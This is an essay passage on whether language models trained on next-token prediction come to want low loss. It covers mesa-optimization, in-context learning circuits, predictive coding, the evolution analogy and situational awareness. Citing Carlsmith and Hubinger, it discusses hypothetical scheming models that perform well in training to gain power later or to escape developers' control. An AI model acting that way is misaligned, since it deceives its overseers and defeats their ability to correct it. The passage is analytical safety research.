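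A year later, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, turned to next-token prediction. Their tokens were lists of numbers. A random rule W generated each sequence by turning one list into the next, with a little noise, and every sequence had a new rule. A network could not store the rules in its weights, so it had to work out each one while reading. Their hypothesis was that the network fits its own estimate Φ of the rule by reducing

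$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

Here $s_{t'}$ is the list at position $t'$, and the sum measures how badly Φ would have predicted the sequence so far. Networks with a single linear attention layer learned to take one gradient step on this sum almost exactly. In full transformers, early layers copied information from the previous token into the current one, producing pairs of inputs and answers that later layers used for fitting. In transformers with three or seven attention layers, the error fell with the length of the text almost exactly as it would after three or seven steps of an improved gradient method.

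The networks could then solve regression problems in context without further training, but not as well as they might have. They had been trained to pair each token with the next, so they also treated each answer as an input and the next, unrelated question as its output. Adding a trained separator token between the examples reduced this problem.

If these networks resemble language models, reading a text does involve an inner learner, but its objective is very different from a human's. Natural selection favored fitness in human ancestors and produced brains that learn from rewards such as sugar and company. Training networks to reduce prediction error produced an inner procedure that also reduces prediction error, on the text so far. The inner objective nearly matches the outer one, so this version of the parallel undermines the expectation that a predictor will learn a stand-in for its training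 objective.

The inner procedure produces an estimate that the network uses for its prediction, but nothing in the procedure chooses between actions or tries to obtain easier data. It is an optimiser in the technical sense that it improves a candidate according to a formula. A spreadsheet that fits a line through some points also minimises squared error, and nobody thinks it has a goal. A network with no separate goal could likewise contain an optimiser, so finding one does not show that the network wants low loss.

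### Do language models learn this way?

The synthetic tasks had a simple mathematical structure that ordinary text lacks. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) both examined whether in-context learning works by gradient descent, and *From Words to Numbers* (2024) still described this as a topic of debate.

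*When Context Sticks* (2026) reviews several rival explanations of in-context learning. One is that it is Bayesian inference, in which the text so far makes some explanations of its source more probable and others less. Another is that a few attention heads (the separate units of attention within a layer) carry a compact description of the task to where the network uses it. The paper cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on such heads in larger models. Researchers are also still developing the optimisation account. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) extends it to another family of synthetic problems, using mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent.

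The most detailed evidence from real language models so far points away from gradient descent. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three base models with three to four billion weights. Each prompt had up to twelve short sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by an unlabelled sentence. They found a procedure that works like looking something up in a table:

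1. The position of each label holds the identity of the label.
2. In one of the models, Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before it, such as complaint or compliment.
3. When the model reaches the new sentence, it works out that sentence's class.
4. About ninety heads in the upper layers find the labels stored with the same class and copy them to the output.

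Gao and Gao tested the steps by altering one part of a prompt and copying the resulting activations into an otherwise identical run. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, replacing an example sentence with one of the opposite class reduced this margin by 2.87 nats, while replacing it with another of the same class changed it by only 0.08. They found no step that resembled fitting a rule or taking a gradient step.

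The models could use only classes they already represented. When a label depended on a class that was hard to read from the model's activations, such as one defined by a word's third letter, extra examples did not help. Adding the missing information by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. This learning is narrower than a child's, since a child can acquire a new concept and then come to care about it.

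What the model learned in training also competes strongly with what it learns from the prompt. When sentences about animals and food were labelled "animal" and "food", the margin in Qwen3-4B was about 5.4 nats. When the labels were swapped, it was about 0.35. The examples therefore contributed around 2.9 nats and the ordinary meanings of the words around 2.5, and the two almost cancelled when they conflicted. With swapped labels, the margin was about zero in a model from the same family with 0.6 billion weights, and 1.05 in one with 8 billion. Larger models follow the prompt more, but the weights still have a lot of influence.

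The real models rely much less on the examples in a prompt when no label has appeared twice. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch to find out why. The networks used a label that appeared only once as readily as a repeated one when it was reliable. When the researchers made the answers to prompts with no repeated label unpredictable, all four networks that learned the task relied less on the examples in those prompts. Training thus adjusted when the networks used their examples, according to what reduced the loss.

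The study covers labelling short sentences with one of two labels, and its findings may not extend to harder tasks or much larger models. Some language models may contain a gradient-like procedure for other problems. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that a model's reading is like a lifetime in which a learner forms new concepts and wants. The procedures researchers have identified are fitting and looking up, and both help the model make its next prediction.

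### Loops in genes and in weights

One critic of Yudkowsky treated this question as decisive, then changed position twice. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* accepts that natural selection produced an inner optimiser, the reward learning in human brains, but denies that gradient descent would do the same. An optimiser repeatedly produces a candidate, scores it and improves it. Genes are well suited to such loops because they build physical structures that last. A brain cell can fire millions of times, so one mutation can add a part that acts repeatedly. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, and a token's information passes through each layer once. For the model to run a seven-step loop, training would have to build seven versions of the step, each in its own layer, which the writer thought would take an unlikely coincidence.

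While drafting the argument, the writer found a paper showing transformers that carry out gradient descent, concluded that it had refuted the argument years earlier, and stopped drafting. The writer later returned to the original view after reading another post about the paper, when the finding seemed to be an odd version of gradient descent in simplified one-layer networks trained on very particular problems.

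A commenter explained that the coincidence is smaller than the post supposed because attention already multiplies and adds in nearly the way a gradient step requires, as the example with the numbers 2 and 4 shows. Each layer therefore has little to learn. The commenter added that most other optimisation procedures could still be very hard for a network to learn. The post also misleadingly describes gradient descent as improving one weight at a time. Gradient descent changes all the weights at every step, although it calculates each change as if the others stayed fixed. Parts that depend on each other can develop together if each is already slightly useful.

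The writer conceded too much at first, since an internal procedure for fitting lines is not the kind of inner optimiser that gives humans their wants. But the writer's return to the original view also goes too far if it means that gradient descent rarely finds such procedures, because von Oswald and colleagues found them in full transformers with up to seven attention layers, on several kinds of synthetic sequence. The writer made a more defensible claim in the comments, that a network running gradient descent on a predictive objective is much less worrying than one that searches for ways to change the world.

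Another commenter pointed out that models that write long chains of reasoning run the whole network thousands of times, and that this looks like a loop. The writer replied that such a loop differs from optimisation within a single run. The distinction is fair for the prediction stage, in which the network does not read its own output.

### Models that keep learning while they run

Engineers can also build in the second level. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a "mesa-layer", a type of attention layer that finds the best-fitting Φ exactly each time a token arrives, with a small penalty for large values. On their synthetic sequences, a network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than a standard transformer with seven attention layers. The learning rule here is designed rather than discovered in training, but the weights still stay fixed while the network runs.

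Two designs from 2025 go further. In Titans, the model has a memory that is itself a small network, and its weights change as the model reads. At each token, the memory predicts a stored value from its key, and a gradient step on the error updates its weights, so surprising material changes the memory more than expected material does. Older contents gradually fade. End-to-end test-time training uses the ordinary prediction loss. The model reads part of a text, takes gradient steps on its own errors, and continues with the changed weights. Its initial training looks for starting weights from which these later steps work well.

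Suppose a story's heroine is called Lima. When her name first appears, the model gives it a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. A gradient step on that error might raise the probability to 0.3 in a similar sentence, for a loss of 1.2. An ordinary transformer could improve as much by attending to the earlier name. The new designs store the information in weights or in a memory, which is useful when the text is too long to keep looking back over.

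These designs have a real two-level process, in which an outer round of gradient descent shapes a learner that then learns for itself.

| | A human life | An ordinary predictor reading a text | A predictor that updates itself while reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learning changes | Synapses | Activations only | A memory or some of the weights |
| What guides the change | Reward signals and errors of prediction | Whatever procedure training has produced | An error that engineers chose |
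| Whether the learner's acts affect what it learns from | Yes | Not with recorded text | Not with recorded text |
| How long the change lasts | Up to decades | Until the text ends | Usually until the text ends |

They also supply the built-in signal that ordinary predictors lack. In end-to-end test-time training, that signal is the prediction loss. If a network ever came to value low loss because of its design, such training would be a natural place to look for it.

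But the signal works differently from a reward in an animal's brain. Pleasure at the taste of jam makes a child more likely to repeat the acts that led to the jam. The error in these designs changes how the model will predict similar text. It does not strengthen any act of seeking predictable text, because a model reading a recorded text performs no such act. A desire for a small error would add nothing to what the update already does. The update is also automatic, so the network does not need to represent the error as good or bad.

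This could change if developers let such a model work for weeks, keep its updates, choose what to read and learn from what it had written. Its acts would then affect its later errors. But a gradient step on a passage the model has written only makes that passage more probable. It does not reinforce the choice to write something easy to predict. An incentive to seek predictable text would need an outer process that rewarded the model for low loss over a whole period of work, like the population-based training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. The model would then have an outer process, an inner learner, a built-in signal and acts that affect the signal, much as animals do.

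### The outcome that a missing lifetime favours

A network in ordinary prediction training has no lifetime of learning, which mainly makes it more likely that the network has no separate goal. The probability of stand-in goals falls most, because in humans these goals grew out of reward signals that genes had built, over years in which people's acts affected what happened to them. A predictor has neither the reward signals nor those years, and its in-context learning does not replace them.

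The invented estimate for low loss as an end was 20% after the discussion of direct scoring. The missing funnel is one more reason not to lower it towards the 5% that the human record suggested, but the missing reward signals are a reason to doubt that the network wants anything at all, so a figure a little below 20% seems reasonable. The difference matters less for low loss as a means, since a goal of that kind would have to be in the weights from one text to the next, whether or not the network also learned while reading.

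## Is the brain's own predictive learning a closer comparison?

If a training run is more like one person's life than like evolution, prediction loss should be compared with whatever a brain reduces as it learns, rather than with fitness. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain largely reduces the error in its predictions of what it will sense next. Human wants would then be evidence about what a predictive learner comes to want.

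### Where evolution fits

In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares humans and language models level by level, in reply to people who call the models "just" next-token predictors.

| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer design | Evolution favours genes that help people survive and reproduce | Companies design systems that will make a profit |
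| Main way of learning | The brain changes its synapses to predict the next sensation better | Gradient descent changes the weights to predict the next token better |
| What learning builds | A model of the world, including facts such as that tigers pounce | A model of the world |
| Low-level workings | Cells that track location, with activity that forms a doughnut shape | Features for the layout of a page, arranged along helices in six dimensions |

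In what neuroscientists call predictive coding, the brain keeps predicting its sensory input and adjusts its synapses in ways that would have made the prediction more accurate. Alexander considers this very close to next-token prediction, though not identical. In his account, which he admits is simplified, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

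Predictive learning need not produce internal processes that look like prediction. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude works out where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The model represents the count as a position along a helix and compares it with the expected line length by a kind of rotation. Prediction training produced this calculation, but the calculation is a way of counting. Similarly, a person doing sums isn't thinking about their next sensation or about reproduction.

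Alexander concedes that comparing next-token prediction with reproduction mixes two levels, although he thinks the comparison is useful for teaching. In his scheme, reproduction corresponds to the companies' profits, and prediction loss corresponds to errors in predicting sensations. Applying the argument from evolution to next-token predictors mixes the same levels. If the levels are matched correctly, human indifference to fitness suggests that a model will not value its maker's profits, which is unsurprising, but leaves open whether the model values low loss.

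Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, draws a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human.) He matches the genome to the program that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained system. He leaves evolution out of the comparison because engineers design the program deliberately.

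In the comparison Byrnes rejects, an automatic outer process searches for an inner algorithm, the outer process does the real design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself once the search is over. He expects the development of AGI to lack at least one of these features. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied flying animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested designs, instead of breeding machines over many generations. People also wrote all the familiar learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks automatic search suits something like image recognition, where the finished program takes little compute to run but is far too complicated to write by hand. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take weeks to run and work by a few simple principles. If every trial of a candidate algorithm lasted months, an evolution-like search would gather too little information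 to design a new one from scratch.

A next-token predictor only partly fits Byrnes's matching. Engineers choose the learning algorithm and training fills in the knowledge, as experience does for a brain, but the finished network then runs with fixed weights, while a person keeps learning. Byrnes imagines a learner who expects demand to fall as prices rise and then encounters many studies in which a minimum wage causes no unemployment. A person reconciles the two by the same process whether studying or solving a problem, and keeps the result. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gradient descent would do this during training, but afterwards the fixed network would have to do it in some other way. Byrnes doubted that a single system would learn to do this well in both ways, but he allowed that the comparison with evolution might be reasonable if one did. That comparison therefore becomes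 more apt as models get better at learning within a text.

### Sixty per cent against four

Pope built on Byrnes's essay to ask which comparison is more informative about a trained system's values. He prefers the comparison with human learning, partly because evolution is a two-level process, while learning changes a brain's circuits directly. He also points out that brains and large networks both have far more adjustable parts than genomes do.

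Pope also argues that human learning provides better evidence than evolution does. Billions of people are alive, with somewhat different brains, rewards and upbringings, but the human species evolved only once. Researchers can watch people learn today and run experiments on them, but can only guess at most of the pressures on early humans. He also thinks evolution had almost no chance of making people value fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept.

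Pope put roughly 60% of the weight on human learning, 4% on evolution and 36% on everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and results in machine learning. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply. In a later note, which gave no new figures, he wrote that he had since learned more about deep learning theory and had moved quite a lot of the weight towards current results in machine learning.

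A ratio of fifteen to one looks too high. Billions of people have nearly the same brain and built-in rewards, so they tell us much less about learners in general than we might expect from their number. Pope's point about direct changes to circuits is stronger, and it is enough reason to rank human learning above evolution as a guide.

However, the lesson he draws from human learning is about reward. People mostly come to value the kinds of things they have found rewarding, not the reward signal itself. Somebody who grew up loving dogs will not want a future without them, and most people wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. A next-token predictor receives no reward during the prediction stage, so the relevant part of human learning is prediction.

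### The dark-room problem

If learning to predict sensations made people value accurate prediction for its own sake, they should love dark, silent, empty rooms, where nothing unexpected happens. Critics raised this objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things keep their surprise low through both action and learning. Surprise here is $-\log p(s \mid m)$, which is prediction loss with a sensation $s$ in place of the next token and the organism's model of the world, $m$, in place of the network. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that an organism can estimate more easily.

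Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the dark-room objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the organism's expectations as well as on how monotonous its surroundings are. If a woodland animal's model gives a probability of 0.2 to an hour of ordinary woodland sights and sounds and 0.01 to an hour of darkness and silence, the surprise is about 1.6 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so the animal should leave the dark room. A cave animal that gave darkness a probability of 0.9 would have a surprise of about 0.1 and should stay, as animals adapted to caves do. Friston attributes these expectations to both evolution and learning. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* defends the same answer and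 counts an aversion to dehydration among the inherited expectations.

Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this makes the principle too easy to satisfy. He imagines robot cameras at a football match that all reduce surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears, one camera stays still because it classes blobs as normal. Another wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag, and a third recognises a pink elephant and flees. Friston answers that selection would keep only the camera with the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark, the philosopher, accepts much of this but doubts that every important feature of the human mind comes from reducing surprise.

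Sun and Firestone (2020) press the objection further in *The Dark Room Problem*. Someone lying in the dark can predict that she will get hungrier and then die, so her hunger need not produce any prediction error. If she also predicts that she will eat, she can remove the error by finding food or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it may be easier. If the prediction is impossible to drop, it is hard to explain how anyone fasts or goes on hunger strike. Friston had suggested that people expect not to occupy dark rooms, but Sun and Firestone think such explanations are false or empty, because a theorist could equally explain dancing by a prediction that one won't stay still. They compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised for explaining nothing.

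Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that organisms hold some favourable predictions with great confidence. A starving animal's body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and the failure of that prediction drives the search for food. They see no essential difference between a desire and a prediction of this kind. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without already knowing what the person wants. They add that people often try to make their own predictions false, as when someone who expects to drink too much tonight asks her friends to stop her.

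People do not seek predictable sensations as such, whether Sun and Firestone or Friston is right. Sun and Firestone argue that people have desires that a drive for accuracy cannot explain. Friston holds that people reduce surprise, but relative to confident expectations of food, warmth and company, which function as desires. A next-token predictor has no such inherited expectations.

### Curiosity and boredom

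A person might still accept some surprise now to predict more accurately over a lifetime. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues use this to explain why people leave dark rooms. Suppose a woman must leave her shelter on 100 days of the coming year, and each trip into unfamiliar country produces 5 units of prediction error, for a total of 500. If she first explores for ten days at 8 units a day, and this cuts the error on each later trip to 2 units, her total is 80 + 200 = 280. If she never had to leave, exploring would only add error. Seth and colleagues use a more complex sum, expected free energy, with a term that favours actions likely to change the agent's beliefs. Friston gave a simpler version in an interview quoted on Slate Star Codex, saying that on entering a dark room we would first turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty.

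Long-run accuracy explains only some of what people enjoy. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song or reread a poem they love, though they learn little from doing so. A terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with hardly any time left to use what she learns. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. Danckert (2023) models boredom as a signal that someone has left a "Goldilocks zone" of mental engagement, so on this view people regulate their engagement rather than their accuracy. Some people also like the dark room. Astral Codex Ten's *jhanas and the dark room problem* passes on the suggestion that sitting quietly in one is wonderful, as Buddhist accounts of meditation describe, but those accounts praise the bliss rather than accurate prediction.

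This evidence is weaker than the Swedish family records, since it consists of everyday examples and theoretical models. None of the letters in the 2020 exchange reports an experiment that measured what people would give up for information or for a more predictable life. Still, the examples are familiar enough that accurate sensory prediction is very unlikely to be people's main goal.

Human curiosity is poor evidence that predictive learning generates goals by itself. Curiosity could be a stand-in goal for accuracy, because looking for things to learn from usually improves one's predictions, and that would fit the pattern the argument from evolution describes. But curious ancestors probably also found more food and avoided more dangers, so selection may have produced a reward for novelty directly.

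### Reward, choice and a disputed theory

The same problem affects every human want. In Byrnes's picture, one system in the brain learns a predictive model of the world and plans with it, and another calculates rewards. In his rough sketch of the anatomy, predictive learning happens mainly in the neocortex and the thalamus, and learning from reward in the basal ganglia. Nobody has ever grown up with only the predictive system, so we can't directly observe what wants that system would produce alone. Reward may have supplied all human wants, or it may have crowded out a liking for accurate prediction that would otherwise have developed.

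People also choose much of what they sense next. Someone who hates surprises can stay at home with familiar books. A predictor in ordinary training reads fixed text that its predictions do not affect, so it cannot avoid surprise by seeking out predictable input, as a person could by walking into a dark room. If developers let a network choose its own training text and rewarded it for low loss, it might pick pages that repeat one word thousands of times.

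Researchers disagree about how far the brain works by prediction. Alexander writes that neuroscientists increasingly regard predictive coding as a key organising principle. *The Problems with Prediction* argues that applying the theory more widely provides more ways to solve the dark-room problem, but makes it harder to explain how a brain could carry out the process. Sun and Firestone credit the theory with lasting contributions and object mainly to attempts to explain everything about the mind with it.

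The comparison with a next-token predictor requires only a modest version of the theory, in which the brain corrects its model after each sensation. A brain can do this without ever planning to make its sensations easier to predict, so evidence that brains learn this way is not evidence that people seek out predictable things. The dark-room problem threatens only the further claim that people act to reduce prediction error.

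### Prediction without a wish to predict

If brains learn partly by reducing prediction error, then humans are learners that do not end up valuing low error for its own sake, which supports half of the conclusion people draw from evolution. Humans have better opportunities to acquire that value than a next-token predictor has, because they learn for decades, have a reward system that could have become attached to the error signal, and can seek out predictable places. That they still did not acquire it makes it somewhat less likely that a predictor values low loss for its own sake.

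The human case weakens the other half, the expectation that some different goal will take the place of low loss. People's wants plausibly come from reward, or from inherited expectations that play the same role, and a predictor in ordinary training has neither. Much of what people learn by prediction, such as how a thrown ball will move, gives them abilities without giving them matching wants. This suggests that a network trained on prediction is more likely to have no separate goal than to have one that replaces low loss.

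On the invented scale, the estimate for low loss as an end was a little below 20% after the discussion of a missing lifetime, and the human case might lower it to about 15%. Lowering it further would require knowing that reward did not crowd out a liking for accuracy in humans. If predictive coding turned out to describe only a small part of how brains learn, most of this small reduction would have to be reversed.

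## Does it matter that the training text describes the objective?

Early humans could not have wanted inclusive fitness, because none of them had the idea. Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, and biologists defined inclusive fitness only in the 1960s. A next-token predictor's training text includes textbooks that define cross-entropy, code that computes it and articles about similar networks. If people fail to value fitness partly because the idea did not exist while selection shaped them, that part of the explanation does not apply to predictors.

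### The missing concept

Selection can spread a trait only if some members of a population have it and others don't. If every moth carried two light copies of the colour gene, a breeder who wanted dark moths would still get light ones, whichever moths he bred. Pope applies this reasoning to the desire for fitness. No ancestral human had a concept of inclusive fitness, so none could value it, and there was no variation in that desire for selection to act on.

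Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested to Pope how this works within one lifetime. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, as with the child who came to want jam. Nobody thinks about copies of their genes just before a reward arrives, so no amount of reward can teach a person to want more copies.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the same problem in terms of how much a genome would have to specify. Early humans could not perceive that DNA existed or that their actions affected its spread. To want fitness, they would have needed an innate model of DNA and of everything that influences fitness, and the genome would have had to encode that model. A desire for food takes far less to specify because people can see, smell and taste food.

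In an online discussion of this argument, one commenter objected that early humans did have related ideas, such as having many descendants or belonging to a powerful family, and that some people value them. A defender replied that these ideas are not fitness itself, since someone who values a powerful family has no particular reason to donate as much sperm as possible. The defender also thought it would take an enormous coincidence for reward circuits that selection had tuned to the old ideas to produce a desire for fitness once people discovered the concept.

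The reply explains why nobody wants inclusive fitness in its exact form. It explains less well why people don't want descendants more strongly. Having as many descendants as possible is close to fitness, and people could think about that goal long before Darwin, yet most of the Swedish cohort did not act on it. This is probably in large part because feedback on fitness comes late and selection influences wants indirectly. Lacking the concept of fitness is therefore one cause among several, and supplying it should change the expected outcome less than Pope's argument suggests.

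### How a predictor gets the concept

A predictor learns about its objective the same way it learns about any other subject in its training text. Suppose a textbook contains the sentence "If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69." A network that has stored the formula can give "0.69" a high probability, so gradient descent favours weights that store it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes two ways a system with a goal can take in information about its training objective. Training can adjust the goal until it matches the objective, or the system can learn about the objective as a fact and keep its old goal. People learned about evolution in the second way, by studying the world. A predictor trained on text about cross-entropy is in a similar position, even though gradient descent stores the fact in its weights.

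After long training on varied tasks, a system with a goal should behave as the objective requires. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe three conditions in which it might end up:

- Its goal has become the objective.
- Its goal is something else, and it serves the objective as a means.
- Its goal has become a pointer, meaning that the system wants whatever its model of the world identifies as the objective.

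A pointer to the objective is useless to a system that has no model of it, so early humans could not have acquired one, but a predictor that has read enough about machine learning could. However, *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that a system with a model of its objective will often start pursuing it as a means to other goals before training creates the pointer. This applies only if the system cares about what happens after its weights have changed and expects training to eventually stop changing it. On this account, text about the objective makes it easier for training to produce a predictor that pursues low loss, whether as an end or as a means.

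### How little the prediction goal adds

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that once a network has a good model of the world, specifying the prediction goal takes almost no extra information. If the network represents a million concepts, singling out one of them takes about 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. If "the loss on the present prediction" is one of those concepts, specifying the goal of low loss takes those 20 bits plus whatever machinery turns a concept into a goal. Natural selection would have had to encode the concept of fitness as well, which would have taken far more bits.

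The argument is weaker than it looks, because 20 bits could single out paperclips just as well. Carlsmith (2023) makes a similar point in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later. A capable system has to represent ideas such as honesty and reward in detail whatever its goals are, so one goal can be simpler than another only in how easily the system can use the concept as a goal. Simplicity therefore makes low loss a serious candidate among a great many possible goals, but doesn't favor it over the others.

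A predictor needs a rule for which data it is predicting, and an agent that wants paperclips needs a rule for counting them in any state of the world. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think the relative complexity of these rules will largely decide whether training favours an honest predictor or an agent with a hidden goal. They suggest that developers could make the honest predictor more likely by collecting data as straightforwardly as possible. A predictor of "everything on these websites from 2015 to 2022" would need a shorter rule than one whose training text had passed through many filters.

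None of this favours wanting low loss over having no separate goal, since both kinds of network need the same rule about their data.

### Selection on brains that understand it

Carlsmith offers a thought experiment about what would happen if evolution's products did have the concept. Imagine that human technology stays at its present level while selection continues for vastly longer than it has so far. He asks which kind of people would come to dominate:

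- people who value inclusive fitness for its own sake;
- people who value something that goes closely with it, such as having as many children as possible, and never aim at fitness;
- people with other long-term goals who maximise their fitness so that their values will have more power later.

For a predictor, these correspond to low loss as an end, a stand-in goal, and low loss as a means. To bring the case closer to machine learning, Carlsmith imagines that selection acts directly on whole brains that can represent all these goals, instead of on genomes that build brains. In the best version, selection acts on such brains from the start, so people might have values quite unlike ours by the time they understood evolution.

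Suppose a woman can either have one more child or help her sister raise three more. Her own child would add 1/2 to her inclusive fitness, and her sister's three would add 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. A woman who simply wants many children would have the child, while a woman who wants fitness would help her sister, even if she wants fitness only in order to spread her ideology. Over enough generations, cases like this would reduce the number of people with stand-in goals, such as wanting many children.

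It would be much harder for selection to separate the woman who wants fitness from the ideologue, because they make the same choices. The only difference selection could act on is the extra thinking the ideologue needs to keep working out that fitness serves her cause. Carlsmith thinks the corresponding extra thinking in an AI system could be enough to matter.

He has no firm view about who would win. He says people today look most like those with stand-in goals, although it seems easy to have far more descendants than most of them do. He also finds it plausible that groups with long-term ideological aims would eventually dominate, since many of the groups that now come closest to maximising reproduction seem to have such aims. Their reproduction would be the human version of low loss as a means. He warns that the analogy has many complications, such as cultural change and the fact that humans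 have no equivalent of an AI system's chance to escape its developers' control.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that developers train further after the prediction stage, and the thought experiment fits the prediction stage less well. Everyone in it already has wants, so no one corresponds to a network with no separate goal. Gradient descent also has to reach a new goal by small changes that each lower the loss. A network that cares only about the present token would not predict better if it cared a little about tomorrow, so it is hard to see how training would turn it into an agent with long-term plans. If a predictor does have a goal, the thought experiment gives a reason to think that access to the concept of loss makes a stand-in goal less likely, and the other two goals more likely, than they were for humans.

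### A late arrival

Understanding of the objective may also come only after most of the learning is over. A network that chooses among 50,000 tokens starts with a loss of about 10.8 nats, because it spreads its probability almost evenly. The small GPT-2 design that Wu and colleagues trained reached 3.28, and a network of that size can hardly follow a paper on machine learning. So a network can reduce its loss by roughly 7.5 nats without understanding the objective. By the time a larger network understands cross-entropy, it already has very good methods of prediction, and a desire for low loss would have to improve on them.

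A network could still develop a desire for low loss after learning what loss is. If it came to understand cross-entropy a tenth of the way through ten trillion tokens, training would still have nine trillion tokens in which to use the concept. The harder problem is that the desire would not improve predictions at any stage, because a network already does best by outputting the probabilities it has estimated. Further training would give gradient descent more opportunities to produce the desire, but would not make the desire any more useful.

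### Knowing the theory and wanting the goal

Many people learn from Darwin's theory what shaped their wants, but they go on wanting the same things, and hardly any of them respond by trying to spread their genes.

This is good evidence that learning about an objective doesn't by itself create a desire for it, but poor evidence about what happens when the outer process can act on that knowledge. Natural selection has had only about six generations to act since 1859, and about two since biologists defined inclusive fitness. In Lo and Zhao's model, a rare behaviour with a small growth advantage needs hundreds of generations to spread widely. Gradient descent, by contrast, keeps adjusting the weights for a long time after they have stored the concept.

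A predictor may also have even less reason than a person to connect the theory to itself. Someone who reads Darwin knows that the book is about people and that she is a person. A network is trained to predict text about cross-entropy in the same way as text about chess openings. To predict a machine learning textbook, it has to know what the authors would write about networks in general.

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, describe the missing knowledge as self-locating. In their example, the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. The paper counts a model as situationally aware only if it understands in technical detail how developers build models like it, can recognise which stage of development it is in, and applies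 this knowledge to itself. A network can learn the technical details from text about machine learning without recognising that they apply to it.

### Does self-knowledge help with the next token?

Whether a network makes that connection during the prediction stage depends partly on whether doing so would lower the loss. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that situational awareness is only minimally relevant to performance in this stage, whereas in later reinforcement learning a model acts and benefits from knowing its situation. They took this as one reason a predictor might stay safe for longer than other systems.

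Even so, they expected the incentive to matter eventually, and listed several ways self-knowledge could help. A network could use it to model how developers choose and clean the data, or examine its own workings to predict text by other AI systems. It could also better predict machine-learning papers, what AI companies will do, and any of its own output that appeared in the training text.

In a comment, Jacob Pfau objected to the word "minimally". He expects situational awareness to become more useful as developers filter their data more strictly, which they have been doing over time, for example by removing duplicates. Suppose a network has already memorised a famous speech. If it knew that developers had removed duplicates, it could infer that a new text beginning with the speech's opening words is probably something else, such as an essay that quotes it. Hubinger replied that he thinks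 situational awareness is relevant during the prediction stage, but less so than in most settings where a model acts directly in the world.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Suppose, with invented figures, that self-knowledge helps with one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss there by 1 nat. The average loss then falls by 0.0001, which is 1/200 of the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found for preparing for later tokens. This is a tiny share of performance, but in a training run of ten trillion tokens, a billion tokens would push the network to use self-knowledge. It would probably learn to do so after it had learned the things that lower the loss more.

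Berglund and colleagues add a route to situational awareness that does not depend on the incentive. A network that models the world in increasing detail will come to represent earlier language models and the companies that made them. They think its world model might eventually include what kind of network it is, because that would make the world model more accurate even if it didn't help predict the next word. In 2023 they judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness. Carlsmith expects that a sufficiently capable network might already be close to situational awareness after the prediction stage, since it would have most of the general knowledge and lack only the knowledge that this knowledge applies to itself.

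Situational awareness would help a network represent its loss as its own. Work by Asvin G. and Lindsey suggests that language models already track how surprising each token was. A network that recognised this signal as the quantity textbooks call cross-entropy would have a clearer concept of its loss than any early human had of fitness. But a network that predicted well to serve an unrelated goal would depend on the same recognition even more, because it would have to know that training might change it, whereas a network that wants low loss on the present token needs no knowledge of training.

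### Descriptions that change behaviour

Training on text about a kind of system can change how a network behaves when it writes as that system. Berglund and colleagues tested this with seven invented chatbots. They trained GPT-3 further on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions", then asked it how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather. The prompt did not mention German, and the model had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers.

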